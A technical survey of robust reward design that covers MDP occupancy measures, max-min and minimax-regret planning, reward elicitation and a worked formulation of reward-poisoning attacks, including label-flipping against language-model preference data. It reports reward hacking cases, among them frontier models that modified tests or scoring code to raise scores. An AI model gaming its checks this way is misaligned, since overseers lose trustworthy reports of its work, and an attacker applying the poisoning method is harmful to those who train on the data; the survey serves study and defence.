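# Robust Reward Design Under Corrupted or Misspecified Reward Signals

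## Reward functions, policies and the ways a reward signal goes wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a language model, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The reward stands in for what somebody wants done, and it is often wrong. The person who wrote it may have left something out, a sensor or scoring program may malfunction, or an attacker may have changed the numbers. Robust reward design, broadly, is the study of how to get good behaviour despite these errors. The *true reward* is the reward function by which people ought to judge the agent's behaviour, and the agent usually has no access to it. The *observed reward* is what the agent receives.

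### Markov decision processes and the occupancy measure

Most of this work models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of:

- a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$, usually finite;
- transition probabilities $P(s,a,s')$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less;
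- a distribution $\sigma$ over starting states.

A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always takes the same action in the same state. The return of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards it earns on average. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, multiply that sum by $1-\gamma$ and call the result the score:

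$$\rho^\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The extra factor does not change the ranking of policies. It makes the return a weighted average of rewards, so a policy's return always lies between the smallest and largest rewards.

The same sum can count visits instead of rewards. The occupancy measure of a policy,

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\mathbb{1}[s_t=s,\,a_t=a]\Big],$$

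is the discounted share of time that the policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. One way to picture it is to let the process stop after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. Then $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ is the chance that the last step was action $a$ in state $s$. The shares are never negative and they add up to one. Since every visit to a pair $(s,a)$ earns $R(s,a)$, grouping the rewards by pair gives

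$$\rho^\pi = \sum_{s,a}\psi^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a) = \langle \psi^\pi, R\rangle.$$

The return is the dot product of two vectors, one set by the policy and the environment and the other by the reward, so it is linear in the reward. A wrong reward changes only the second vector.

Suppose a robot starts in a hallway, with $\gamma = 0.9$. It can wait there for a reward of 0.2 per step, or move to the kitchen for a reward of 0 and stay there for a reward of 1 per step. Waiting forever puts all the occupancy on waiting, for a return of 0.2. Moving immediately puts 0.1 on the move and 0.9 on staying in the kitchen, for a return of 0.9. Suppose a broken sensor then reports 1 for every step of waiting. The occupancies don't change, but the observed returns are now 1 for waiting and 0.9 for moving, so the robot waits and earns a true return of 0.2.

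Some occupancy vectors are impossible. The robot cannot spend time in the kitchen without having got there, and the Bellman flow constraints express exactly this requirement. For every state $s$,

$$\sum_a \psi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\sigma(s) + \gamma\sum_{\tilde s,\tilde a}P(\tilde s,\tilde a,s)\,\psi(\tilde s,\tilde a), \qquad \psi(s,a)\ge 0.$$

The left side is the time spent in $s$. The right side is the share that starts there plus the discounted share that flows in from all states, including $s$. For the kitchen, the constraint is $0.9 = 0 + 0.9\times(0.1+0.9)$, which holds. Every policy's occupancy measure satisfies these constraints. Conversely, any vector that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of some policy, which can be recovered by dividing: $\pi(a|s) = \psi(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\psi(s,a')$. The division fails in a state that the policy never visits. The policy can do anything there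 without changing its occupancy measure, so several policies can share one measure, as *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out. Banihashem and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every policy reaches every state.

The constraints are all linear, so the valid occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid in $|S|\cdot|A|$ dimensions. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, treat this polytope as the space of everything an agent can achieve in an environment. Ordinary planning means finding the point in it with the largest dot product with $R$. This is a linear program, which standard software solves routinely. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses the dual program, which finds the smallest state values $v$ such that $v(s) \ge R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')v(s')$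 for all $s$ and $a$. The solution is the optimal value function, which gives the best return available from each state.

A tiny change in the reward can completely change the optimal behaviour, but the loss in return stays small if the error is small everywhere. The linear program always has a solution at a corner of its polytope, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. As the reward vector turns, the best corner stays the same for a while and then jumps to another, perhaps far away. To bound the loss, suppose the observed and true rewards differ by at most $\delta$ at every state-action pair. Occupancies sum to one, so each policy's return shifts by at most $\delta$, and the policy that is optimal for the observed reward has a true return within $2\delta$ of the best possible.

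### Three sources of error

That bound is enough only if reward errors are small everywhere, and they often aren't. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) considered assuming a uniform bound of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, but rejected it because all of their motivating examples violated it. A state can have a very high observed reward and a true reward of zero. Such errors have three sources.

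The first is misspecification by the designer, who writes or learns a *proxy reward* in good faith as a stand-in for the true one. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

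The second source is a faulty reward channel, where the reward is specified correctly but the signal becomes corrupted on its way to the agent. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports an example from an experiment that trained a language model on human ratings. A software bug flipped the sign of both the reward and a penalty that kept the text close to natural language. Raters had instructions to mark sexually explicit text very low, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write only such text, in fluent English.

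Many language models now train against automatic checkers, which have faults of their own. For example, a checker that compares strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such faults and conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. The dot product explains much of this. Suppose a checker randomly accepts wrong answers with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones with probability $\rho^-$. If the true reward is $r$, the expected observed reward is $\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)r$. Every policy's return is shifted and scaled by the same amounts, so the ranking of policies stays the same as long as $\rho^+ + \rho^- < 1$. In one experiment from the survey, a model's accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 4.82% to 72.02% even though the rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions,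 compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Another model collapsed at 30%, so the theory doesn't fully explain the results. Errors that depend on the content of the answer can do more harm. When a checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python", accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

The third source is *reward poisoning*, in which an attacker alters rewards during training so that the agent learns a policy of the attacker's choosing, the *target policy*. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, say this could happen in recommender systems and untrusted simulators. Language models can also be vulnerable, because developers often train them on human judgements of which of two outputs is better. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) studies a malicious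 annotator who can only flip those judgements, and looks for the fewest flips that produce a given reward function. An agent without any defence adopts the target policy, which can perform arbitrarily badly under the true reward.

Everitt and colleagues put all of these cases into one formal model, in which a corruption function turns the true reward of each state into an observed one. The model is convenient, but it leaves out differences that matter a great deal when choosing a remedy. A designer has usually tried the proxy somewhere and seen acceptable behaviour, a broken channel may be reliable in only some states, and an attacker wants to reach a goal with little effort. Each of these facts is evidence about the true reward, and a method that relies on the wrong one for the case at hand will help little.

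### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* occurs when an agent earns a high observed reward by doing something its designers did not want, as the boat in the lagoon did. It does not require cunning. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that were trained on the score of the dungeon game NetHack and learned to stay near the top of the dungeon, killing monsters for easy points, instead of working towards the end of the game. Human judges do not reliably prevent reward hacking. In another case from the same paper, people watched a robot hand through a camera and judged whether it had grasped an object, and the robot learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes capable models that raised their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code.

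A typical sign of a misspecified reward is that the proxy reward and the true reward rise together at first and then diverge. *What Broke & Why* (2026) documents a training run in which a language model could earn points for searching a lot, for citations that looked well grounded and for correct formatting. Its reward held near 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

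*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) defines a proxy as hackable if there are two policies such that moving from one to the other raises the return under the proxy and lowers it under the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot can clean any of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but less true reward (1 versus 2). A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, provided that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between.

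Even that safety is lost when policies can be randomised. Suppose the robot cleans the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.6 and otherwise does nothing. Its expected return is 1.2 under both the second proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen earns 1 under the proxy and 2 under the true reward, so switching from this policy to the randomised one raises the proxy return by 0.2 and lowers the true return by 0.8. If two reward vectors point in different directions within the polytope, some movement raises one return and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same return. This standard is demanding, because a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice, but it means that writing a more careful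 proxy will rarely rule hacking out.

### From an assumption to a plausible set

Most methods for coping with a wrong reward share a pattern, though they look very different. Each begins with an assumption about how the observed reward arose. The assumption rules out some candidates for the true reward, and those that remain form the *plausible set*. The method then looks for something that does well across that set.

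Banihashem and colleagues assume that an attacker made the smallest change that would force the target policy. Their set of plausible true rewards contains every reward function from which such an attack would have produced the observed one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the designer's proxy led to good behaviour in the environment the designer wrote it for. If that environment had no lava, a true reward that penalises lava is as plausible as one that ignores it. Its method also assigns probabilities to the rewards in the plausible set. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes only that the proxy is sufficiently correlated with the true reward.

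There are also several ways to define good performance across a set of rewards. A max-min policy has the highest return under the worst reward in the set, while a minimax-regret policy minimizes the largest shortfall from the best policy for the same reward. Both guarantees require the true reward to be in the set. Widening the set makes this more likely, but the resulting policies are more cautious and perform worse.

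Without an assumption connecting the observed reward to the true one, the plausible set contains every reward function. Whatever the agent does, some function in that set gives no reward for it and a high reward for something else. Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect and give the example of a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The robot could treat the shower reward as corrupt and bake cakes instead, but it has no way to rule out that the cake reward is the corrupt one.

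More data from the same source does not help. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show this for checkers of language-model answers in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. The complete training record has the same distribution whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong, so no monitor that reads only the record can distinguish the two cases. Outside checks on some of the accepted answers do help, because each check eliminates the candidates inconsistent with its result.

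### Choosing a policy and choosing a reward

The last step of the pattern, choosing something that does well, covers two different problems. In one, the observed reward is already given, the true reward is uncertain, and the agent (or whoever builds it) has to choose a policy. The defence against poisoning and the lava example are both problems of this kind.

In the other problem, *reward design*, the choice is the reward itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set it out with four ingredients: a true reward, a model of the world without rewards, a set of proxy rewards to choose from, and a model of how the agent will behave under each proxy. Leaving aside what the reward costs the designer to pay, the problem is

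$$\max_{R'}\ \langle \psi(R'), R\rangle \quad\text{where}\quad \psi(R')\in\arg\max_{\psi}\,\langle\psi,R'\rangle,$$

with $R$ the true reward and $R'$ the one that the designer hands over. The designer in this problem may know exactly what they want. The uncertainty lies in the agent's response, and the best $R'$ need not equal $R$. An agent with limited abilities, for instance, may do better by the true reward when it pursues a different one.

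The jump between corners makes the response hard to rely on. Suppose someone wants the hallway robot in the kitchen, must pay for each step it spends there, and believes that waiting is worth 0.2 per step to the robot. A payment of 0.23 is just enough, since moving then has a return of $0.9\times 0.23 = 0.207$. But if waiting is actually worth 0.21, the robot never leaves the hallway. A payment of 0.3 costs more but still works if waiting is worth a quarter more than estimated.

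## Choosing one policy for a set of possible rewards

Suppose a planner has a plausible set and must commit to one policy before learning which reward in the set is true. The planner knows how the environment works, so only the reward is uncertain. Information about rewards often comes as linear inequalities. An expert may put upper and lower limits on some values, or a user may prefer one outcome to another, which means that its reward is at least as high. Collecting the inequalities gives a plausible set of the form

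$$\mathcal{R}=\{R : CR\le d\},$$

where each row of the matrix $C$, with the matching entry of $d$, expresses one inequality. Like the set of occupancy measures, this is a polytope.

### The max-min policy as a linear program

One option is the max-min policy, which maximises return under the worst plausible reward. Much of the work on this problem goes back to *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003). Its main example is a robot that must cross a mapped room while an opponent watches through a hidden sensor. The robot is penalised whenever it is in view, so each sensor position gives a different reward function, and the robot must choose a route without knowing which one applies. This is a zero-sum game, and both sides usually do best by randomising. On a map with 32 possible sensor positions, the opponent's best strategy used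 four of them 99% of the time.

The opponent can also be imaginary. McMahan and colleagues describe a contest for welding robots with three judges, who care about speed, power consumption and precision, any of whom can eliminate a robot. The best policy to enter is the one whose lowest score from the judges is highest.

If the plausible set is a short list $R_1,\dots,R_K$, a single linear program finds the max-min policy. It chooses an occupancy measure $\psi$ and a number $t$, and maximises $t$ subject to $t\le\langle\psi,R_k\rangle$ for every $k$. A polytope contains infinitely many rewards, so the problem becomes

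$$\max_{\psi}\ \min_{R:\,CR\le d}\ \langle\psi,R\rangle.$$

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that duality can remove the inner minimisation. Take any vector $y\ge 0$, with one entry for each inequality, such that $C^\top y=-\psi$. Then every plausible reward satisfies

$$\langle\psi,R\rangle = -y^\top CR \ \ge\ -y^\top d,$$

because $CR\le d$ and $y$ has no negative entries. So $-d^\top y$ is a floor under the policy's return. Linear programming duality guarantees that the highest such floor equals the true worst case, and the planner can search for the policy and the floor together:

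$$\max_{\psi,\,y}\ -d^\top y \quad\text{subject to}\quad C^\top y=-\psi,\quad y\ge 0,\quad \psi \text{ satisfies the Bellman flow constraints.}$$

For instance, suppose each reward lies in its own interval and the lower limits form the vector $l$. The best $y$ puts weight $\psi(s,a)$ on each lower limit and zero on each upper limit, which gives a worst-case return of $\langle\psi,l\rangle$. The planner can therefore replace every reward with its lower limit and plan as usual.

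The method works for any bounded polytope, even if the constraints link rewards in different states. Uncertain transition probabilities are much harder to handle because the return is not linear in them. Grand-Clément also proves that the planner can do equally well with policies that depend only on the current state, although the best one may have to randomise. For example, if one of two actions pays 1 per step and the other pays 0, and the planner doesn't know which is which, always choosing the same action guarantees only 0, while a fair coin flip at each step guarantees an average of 0.5 per step.

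These results assume that the agent never sees its true rewards. If it did, it could try one of the two actions, observe the reward, and then keep taking the better action, which gives a return of 0.95 when $\gamma=0.9$. An agent with an unreliable reward signal usually has no such feedback, so the assumption is reasonable.

### Minimax regret

A max-min policy can sacrifice a lot to prepare for a reward under which no policy does well. The alternative is to judge each policy against what was achievable. Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, measure the gap between the policy chosen in advance and the best policy that one could have chosen after learning the reward. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, build up the criterion in three stages, starting with the pairwise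 regret between two policies, written here as occupancy measures $\psi$ and $\varphi$:

$$\mathrm{PMR}(\psi,\varphi)=\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\ \langle\varphi,R\rangle-\langle\psi,R\rangle.$$

This is the most that the planner could gain by switching from $\psi$ to $\varphi$. The maximum regret of $\psi$ is its pairwise regret against the most damaging alternative, and minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any policy achieves:

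$$\mathrm{MR}(\psi)=\max_{\varphi}\ \mathrm{PMR}(\psi,\varphi),\qquad \mathrm{MMR}=\min_{\psi}\ \mathrm{MR}(\psi).$$

If a policy has a maximum regret of 4, no other policy can beat it by more than 4, whichever plausible reward is true.

Max-min and minimax regret can lead to different policies. Consider a single state with three actions, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and two possible rewards, $R_1=(10,0,5)$ and $R_2=(0,8,5)$. With only one state, the occupancy measure is the probability of each action.

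| Policy | Return under $R_1$ | Return under $R_2$ | Worst return | Regret under $R_1$ | Regret under $R_2$ | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $a$ | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Always $b$ | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Always $c$ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| $c$ with probability 0.8, $a$ with 0.2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The max-min policy always plays $c$, which guarantees 5. No policy can guarantee more. If $R_1$ has probability 0.4 and $R_2$ has probability 0.6, the average reward is 4 for $a$, 4.8 for $b$ and 5 for $c$. Since no policy averages more than 5, none can earn more than 5 under both $R_1$ and $R_2$.

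Regret is measured against the best achievable returns, which are 10 under $R_1$ and 8 under $R_2$. Always playing $c$ gives regrets of 5 and 3. Moving probability $p$ from $c$ to $a$ changes these to $5-5p$ and $3+5p$, which both equal 4 at $p=0.2$. No policy has a lower maximum regret. If the two rewards are equally likely, the best achievable return averages 9 and no policy chosen in advance averages more than 5, so every policy has an average regret of at least 4, and therefore a maximum regret of at least 4. Compared with always playing $c$, the mixed policy lowers the maximum regret from 5 to 4, but it also lowers the guaranteed return from 5 to 4.

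The criteria differ because max-min compares raw returns across different reward functions, whereas regret compares policies only under the same reward function. Suppose $R_2$ gave 5 more for every action, making it $(5,13,10)$. The regrets would not change, because the differences between the actions would stay the same. But the max-min policy would change from always playing $c$ to an even mixture of $a$ and $c$. If instead a third plausible reward function gave 0 for every action, every policy would have a worst return of 0. Max-min would then rank all policies equally, while the minimax-regret policy would stay the same.

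Max-min is therefore more sensible when the rewards have a meaningful zero and a low return would be disastrous, as in the welding contest. Minimax regret suits cases where the zero point is arbitrary, as it often is when people state their preferences or a model learns them from comparisons. Both criteria require the candidate rewards to share a unit, since doubling $R_2$ alone would change the choice under either one. Under minimax regret, adding an option can also change the choice among the others. Without action $a$, the minimax-regret policy would play $b$ with probability 0.375, but with $a$ available it never plays $b$.

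### Constraint generation and nondominated policies

Minimax regret is also easy to compute for a short list of rewards. The planner computes the best possible return $V^*(R_k)$ for each one, then minimises $\delta$ subject to $V^*(R_k)-\langle\psi,R_k\rangle\le\delta$ for every $k$. Polytopes are harder because the imaginary adversary picks both a reward and a policy to compare with. The comparison policy's return is a product of these two unknowns, which is not linear, so duality no longer reduces the problem to one small linear program. Regret is convex in the reward, so it is largest at a corner of the polytope, but there can be far too many corners to list. If each of fifty rewards can lie anywhere in its own interval, the polytope has $2^{50}$ corners, or about $10^{15}$.

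Regan and Boutilier, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), get around this with constraint generation, which keeps a short list of rewards and adds to it only when necessary. The method alternates between two steps:

1. A master program finds the policy with the lowest maximum regret over the rewards on the list.
2. An adversary program searches the whole plausible set for the reward under which that policy has the most regret. If this regret exceeds the master program's figure, the reward joins the list.

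In the three-action example, suppose the list starts with only $R_1$. The master program picks $a$, which has a regret of 0. The adversary program finds $R_2$, under which $a$ has a regret of 8, and adds it to the list. The master program now picks the mixture of $c$ and $a$, which has a regret of 4. The adversary program finds no reward function that gives this mixture a higher regret, so the process stops. In each round, the master program's regret is a lower bound on the minimax regret and the adversary program's is an upper bound, so a planner can stop early once the two bounds are close.

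McMahan and colleagues had already used a similar approach for max-min. Their Double Oracle algorithm keeps short lists of robot paths and sensor placements, solves the game restricted to those lists, then adds each side's best reply. In tests with 16 to 328 possible placements, it finished in 14 to 47 rounds.

The adversary program is the bottleneck in computing a minimax-regret policy. It is a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and finding an exact policy is NP-hard. Dropping the whole-number requirement turns the program into an ordinary linear program. In Regan and Boutilier's tests on random MDPs, this changed the computed minimax regret by well under 10% on average.

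Listing the policies the adversary could use for comparison in advance can also speed up this step. Regan and Boutilier (2010) call a policy *nondominated* if it is optimal for at least one plausible reward. The adversary needs only these policies, because the most damaging comparison is always with the best policy for the chosen reward. In the example, $a$ is optimal for $R_1$ and $b$ for $R_2$. If mixtures of the two rewards are also plausible, $c$ is nondominated too, because it is the best action under $0.4R_1+0.6R_2=(4,\,4.8,\,5)$. With the full list, the planner can replace the mixed-integer program with one small linear program per nondominated policy.

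Their πWitness algorithm builds the list starting from a single optimal policy. It changes one action in one state and checks whether some plausible reward makes the altered policy better than every policy found so far. If so, it adds the optimal policy for that reward. The list is complete when no such change leads to a new policy. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2011) gives a faster method. Each nondominated policy is optimal throughout a convex region of the plausible set, and these regions tile the set, so the algorithm can start in one and cross into neighbouring regions until it has visited them all.

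The number of nondominated policies depends mostly on how many parameters define the reward, and much less on the number of states. When the reward depended on two features of the state, Regan and Boutilier found an average of about 3.5 nondominated policies in MDPs with 4 states and 11 in MDPs with 64 states. In MDPs with 64 states, the average rose from 2 policies with two reward parameters to 760 with six and 6,116 with eight.

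A partial list can be enough. If, for every plausible reward, the best policy on the list is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, then the policy chosen using the list has a maximum regret within $2\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible. In problems with 256 states and six reward parameters, a list of 500 policies brought the relative error in minimax regret below 2%.

### Asking questions to shrink the set

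*Reward elicitation* shrinks the plausible set by asking somebody about the reward, and regret helps identify which questions to ask. In the three-action example, asking about $c$ wouldn't help, since $c$ is worth 5 either way. Asking whether $a$ is worth at least 5 brings the regret to zero.

Regan and Boutilier (2009) ask questions of the form "is the reward for this action in this state at least $b$?", where $b$ is the midpoint of that reward's current interval, so either answer halves the interval. They tried two rules for choosing the next question. The simpler rule picks the widest interval. The *current solution* rule multiplies each interval's width by the time that the current policy, or the adversary's comparison policy, spends on that state-action pair, and picks the largest product. Learning more about a reward that neither policy collects won't reduce the regret between them.

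On 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, the current-solution rule reduced maximum regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. At that point the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total width. The widest-interval rule shrank them to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. Finding an optimal policy can therefore require much less information than fully specifying the reward.

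In a larger test, the task was to divide computing resources between two servers, with 90 states and 10 actions. The regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which concerned only 12% of the 900 state-action pairs. Questions guided by the max-min policy covered 68% of the pairs and led to worse policies, even by the max-min standard.

The answers in these experiments came from a simulated user who never made mistakes. Real people find it hard to put numbers on individual rewards, and they may confuse the immediate reward of a state with the value of what it leads to.

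*Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) combines elicitation with nondominated policies. Each answer rules out some rewards, and the algorithm drops policies that are no longer optimal for any remaining reward. It then adds new policies where the list is least accurate. The main test modeled a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. Its reward has twelve parameters, including the penalties for delays and intrusive prompts, which a caregiver would have to supply. Starting with less than 5% of the nondominated policies, the algorithm cut the bound on regret to 20% of its initial value after about 12 questions and found the optimal policy after about 60. With a fixed list of policies, the bound stopped falling at roughly 18%.

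Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) put such questions to real people in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. Participants compared pairs of outcomes for a heart-transplant system, described by measures such as deaths on the waiting list, results after surgery and equity. Each answer rules out the weightings of these measures that contradict it, though the method can allow for some error in the answers. Participants needed about 40 questions on average. Judged by the resulting weights, current US policy achieves 66% of the best result possible with hindsight, while the researchers' optimised policy achieves 95%.

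Eliminating weights this way bounds the remaining error after the questions are answered, but doesn't limit the number of questions in advance. Regret-based elicitation has the same drawback. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore added a second phase with a provable bound on the expected number of questions.

### Reducing excessive caution

The usual objection to worst-case planning is that it gives up too much to guard against unlikely rewards. Minimax regret and elicitation both help, but how much the policy gives up also depends heavily on the shape of the set of plausible rewards. If each reward has its own interval, the worst case puts every reward at its lower limit at once, which may be very unlikely.

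Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, study sets in which the errors share a budget. The set contains every reward $R$ with $\|R-R_0\|_p\le\alpha$, where $R_0$ is a best guess and $\alpha$ is the budget. The worst-case return is then

$$\langle\psi,R_0\rangle-\alpha\,\|\psi\|_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

For finite $p$ above 1, the adversary does the most damage by lowering rewards most where the agent spends most of its time, so a policy that spreads the agent's time more widely can lose less. For example, a policy that divides time equally among 100 state-action pairs can lose up to $\alpha$ if each reward can be wrong by $\alpha$ independently, but only up to $\alpha/10$ if the Euclidean distance between $R$ and $R_0$ is at most $\alpha$ (the case $p=2$).

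Standard robust planning algorithms lose this benefit because they work state by state and let the adversary choose a new reward function at each one. This has the same effect as enlarging the plausible set until the rewards in different states are independent. Gadot and colleagues avoid this by optimising the formula above directly. But a smaller set protects against fewer errors, so using one requires some reason to believe that the errors share a budget. Assuming that a proxy correlates with the true reward is another way to link the errors in different states.

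A planner can also choose how much return under the best-guess reward to give up for a better return in the worst case. Xu and Mannor (2006) compute the whole trade-off between the two. In the three-action example, if $R_1$ is the best guess, playing $a$ with probability $p$ and $c$ otherwise earns $5+5p$ under $R_1$ and at least $5-5p$ under any of the possible rewards. Each extra unit of return under $R_1$ therefore lowers the guaranteed return by one unit, which somebody who is fairly confident in $R_1$ may find worthwhile.

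Finally, the planner may be able to prepare more than one policy. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, consider cases where the planner has time to prepare only $k$ policies but learns the truth shortly before the agent acts. In medicine, for instance, each treatment protocol may need its own clinical validation. With the three actions above, preparing both $a$ and $b$ would eliminate regret.

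Their benchmarks include a maintenance problem with uncertain labour and material costs, as well as problems with uncertain transitions. Adding a second policy produced the largest drop in regret in every benchmark, and brought the regret to zero in two of them. Their algorithm considers only deterministic policies, which can increase the worst regret when $k=1$. In the three-action example, the best deterministic policy has a worst regret of 5, compared with 4 for the best randomized policy. The approach also depends on learning the true reward in time, which is realistic for the price of a repair but much less so when the reward signal itself is corrupt.

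## How reward poisoning works and when it is feasible

An attacker who poisons rewards usually tries to change them as little as possible, since large changes take more resources and are easier to notice. Defences that rely on this tendency need a precise statement of the attacker's problem.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, consider an attacker who knows the true reward $R$ and how the environment works. The attacker picks a deterministic target policy $\pi_\dagger$ and replaces $R$ with a poisoned reward $\hat R$. When only the rewards change, the problem is

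$$\min_{\hat R}\ \|\hat R-R\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle\psi^{\pi_\dagger},\hat R\rangle\ \ge\ \langle\psi^{\pi},\hat R\rangle+\epsilon\quad\text{for every deterministic }\pi\neq\pi_\dagger.$$

The norm measures the size of the change, and $\epsilon>0$ is the attack margin, the amount by which the target policy's return must exceed that of every other deterministic policy. Without a margin, another policy could tie with the target and the agent might choose that one instead. A wide margin also helps the attack succeed if the agent plans or learns imprecisely. The constraint leaves out randomised policies because one that almost always follows the target has almost the same return, so no attack could keep a fixed margin between the two. A well-meaning designer who wants to teach a particular policy faces much the same problem.

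There are $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies, which is over a million with 10 states and 4 actions. The attacker needs to check only the target policy's neighbours, which are the policies that differ from it in a single state. In this example there are 30. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the target beats every deterministic policy by $\epsilon$ if and only if it beats every neighbour by $\epsilon$.

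To see why, suppose the target beats all its neighbours by at least $\epsilon$. Then no single change of action improves it, so it is optimal. Now take a rival that differs from the target in several states. Since the target is strictly better, switching the rival to the target's action raises the rival's return in at least one of those states. Repeating such switches until only one difference remains gives a neighbour of the target that does at least as well as the original rival. The target therefore beats the rival by at least as much as it beats this neighbour, which is at least $\epsilon$.

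The argument holds only if every policy reaches every state. Suppose the attacker wants the hallway robot to wait in the hallway and, if it is ever in the kitchen, to stand still instead of spinning. A robot that waits never reaches the kitchen, so its return is the same whichever action it would take there. No reward function can create a margin between policies that differ only in the kitchen, so the attacker's problem has no solution. Banihashem and colleagues avoid this in one of their test environments by giving every move a 10% chance of sending the agent to a random state.

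If every policy reaches every state and rewards can take any value, the problem always has a solution. The attacker can lower the rewards of all non-target actions until the margins hold. This doesn't change the target policy's return, because that policy never takes those actions.

### Two worked examples

Banihashem and colleagues illustrate the attack with a single state and seven actions. The true rewards of $a_1$, $a_4$ and $a_7$ are 10, 3 and 9, and those of the other four are below 7. The attacker wants the agent to choose $a_4$ by a margin of 1, and the attack cost is Euclidean ($p=2$).

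With one state, the return of a deterministic policy is just the reward of its action. Let $x$ be the poisoned reward of $a_4$. Every other action must then be worth at most $x-1$, and the cheapest way to bring down an action that is worth more is to lower it to exactly $x-1$. If only $a_1$ and $a_7$ need lowering, the squared cost is

$$(x-3)^2+\big(10-(x-1)\big)^2+\big(9-(x-1)\big)^2=(x-3)^2+(11-x)^2+(10-x)^2.$$

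Setting the derivative to zero gives $(x-3)-(11-x)-(10-x)=0$, so $3x=24$ and $x=8$. The poisoned rewards of $a_1$, $a_4$ and $a_7$ are 7, 8 and 7. The other four rewards were already below 7, so the attacker does not change them. The Euclidean distance between the original and poisoned rewards is $\sqrt{3^2+5^2+2^2}=\sqrt{38}$, or about 6.16. An agent that maximizes the poisoned rewards picks $a_4$ and earns a true reward of 3 instead of 10.

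A smaller margin would save surprisingly little. With a margin close to zero, all three rewards would end up near 7.33 and the cost would still be about 5.35. The choice of norm makes more difference:

| Cost | $a_1$ (true reward 10) | $a_4$ (true reward 3) | $a_7$ (true reward 9) | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes ($p=1$) | 10 | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| Euclidean ($p=2$) | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6.16 |
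| Largest change ($p=\infty$) | 6 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

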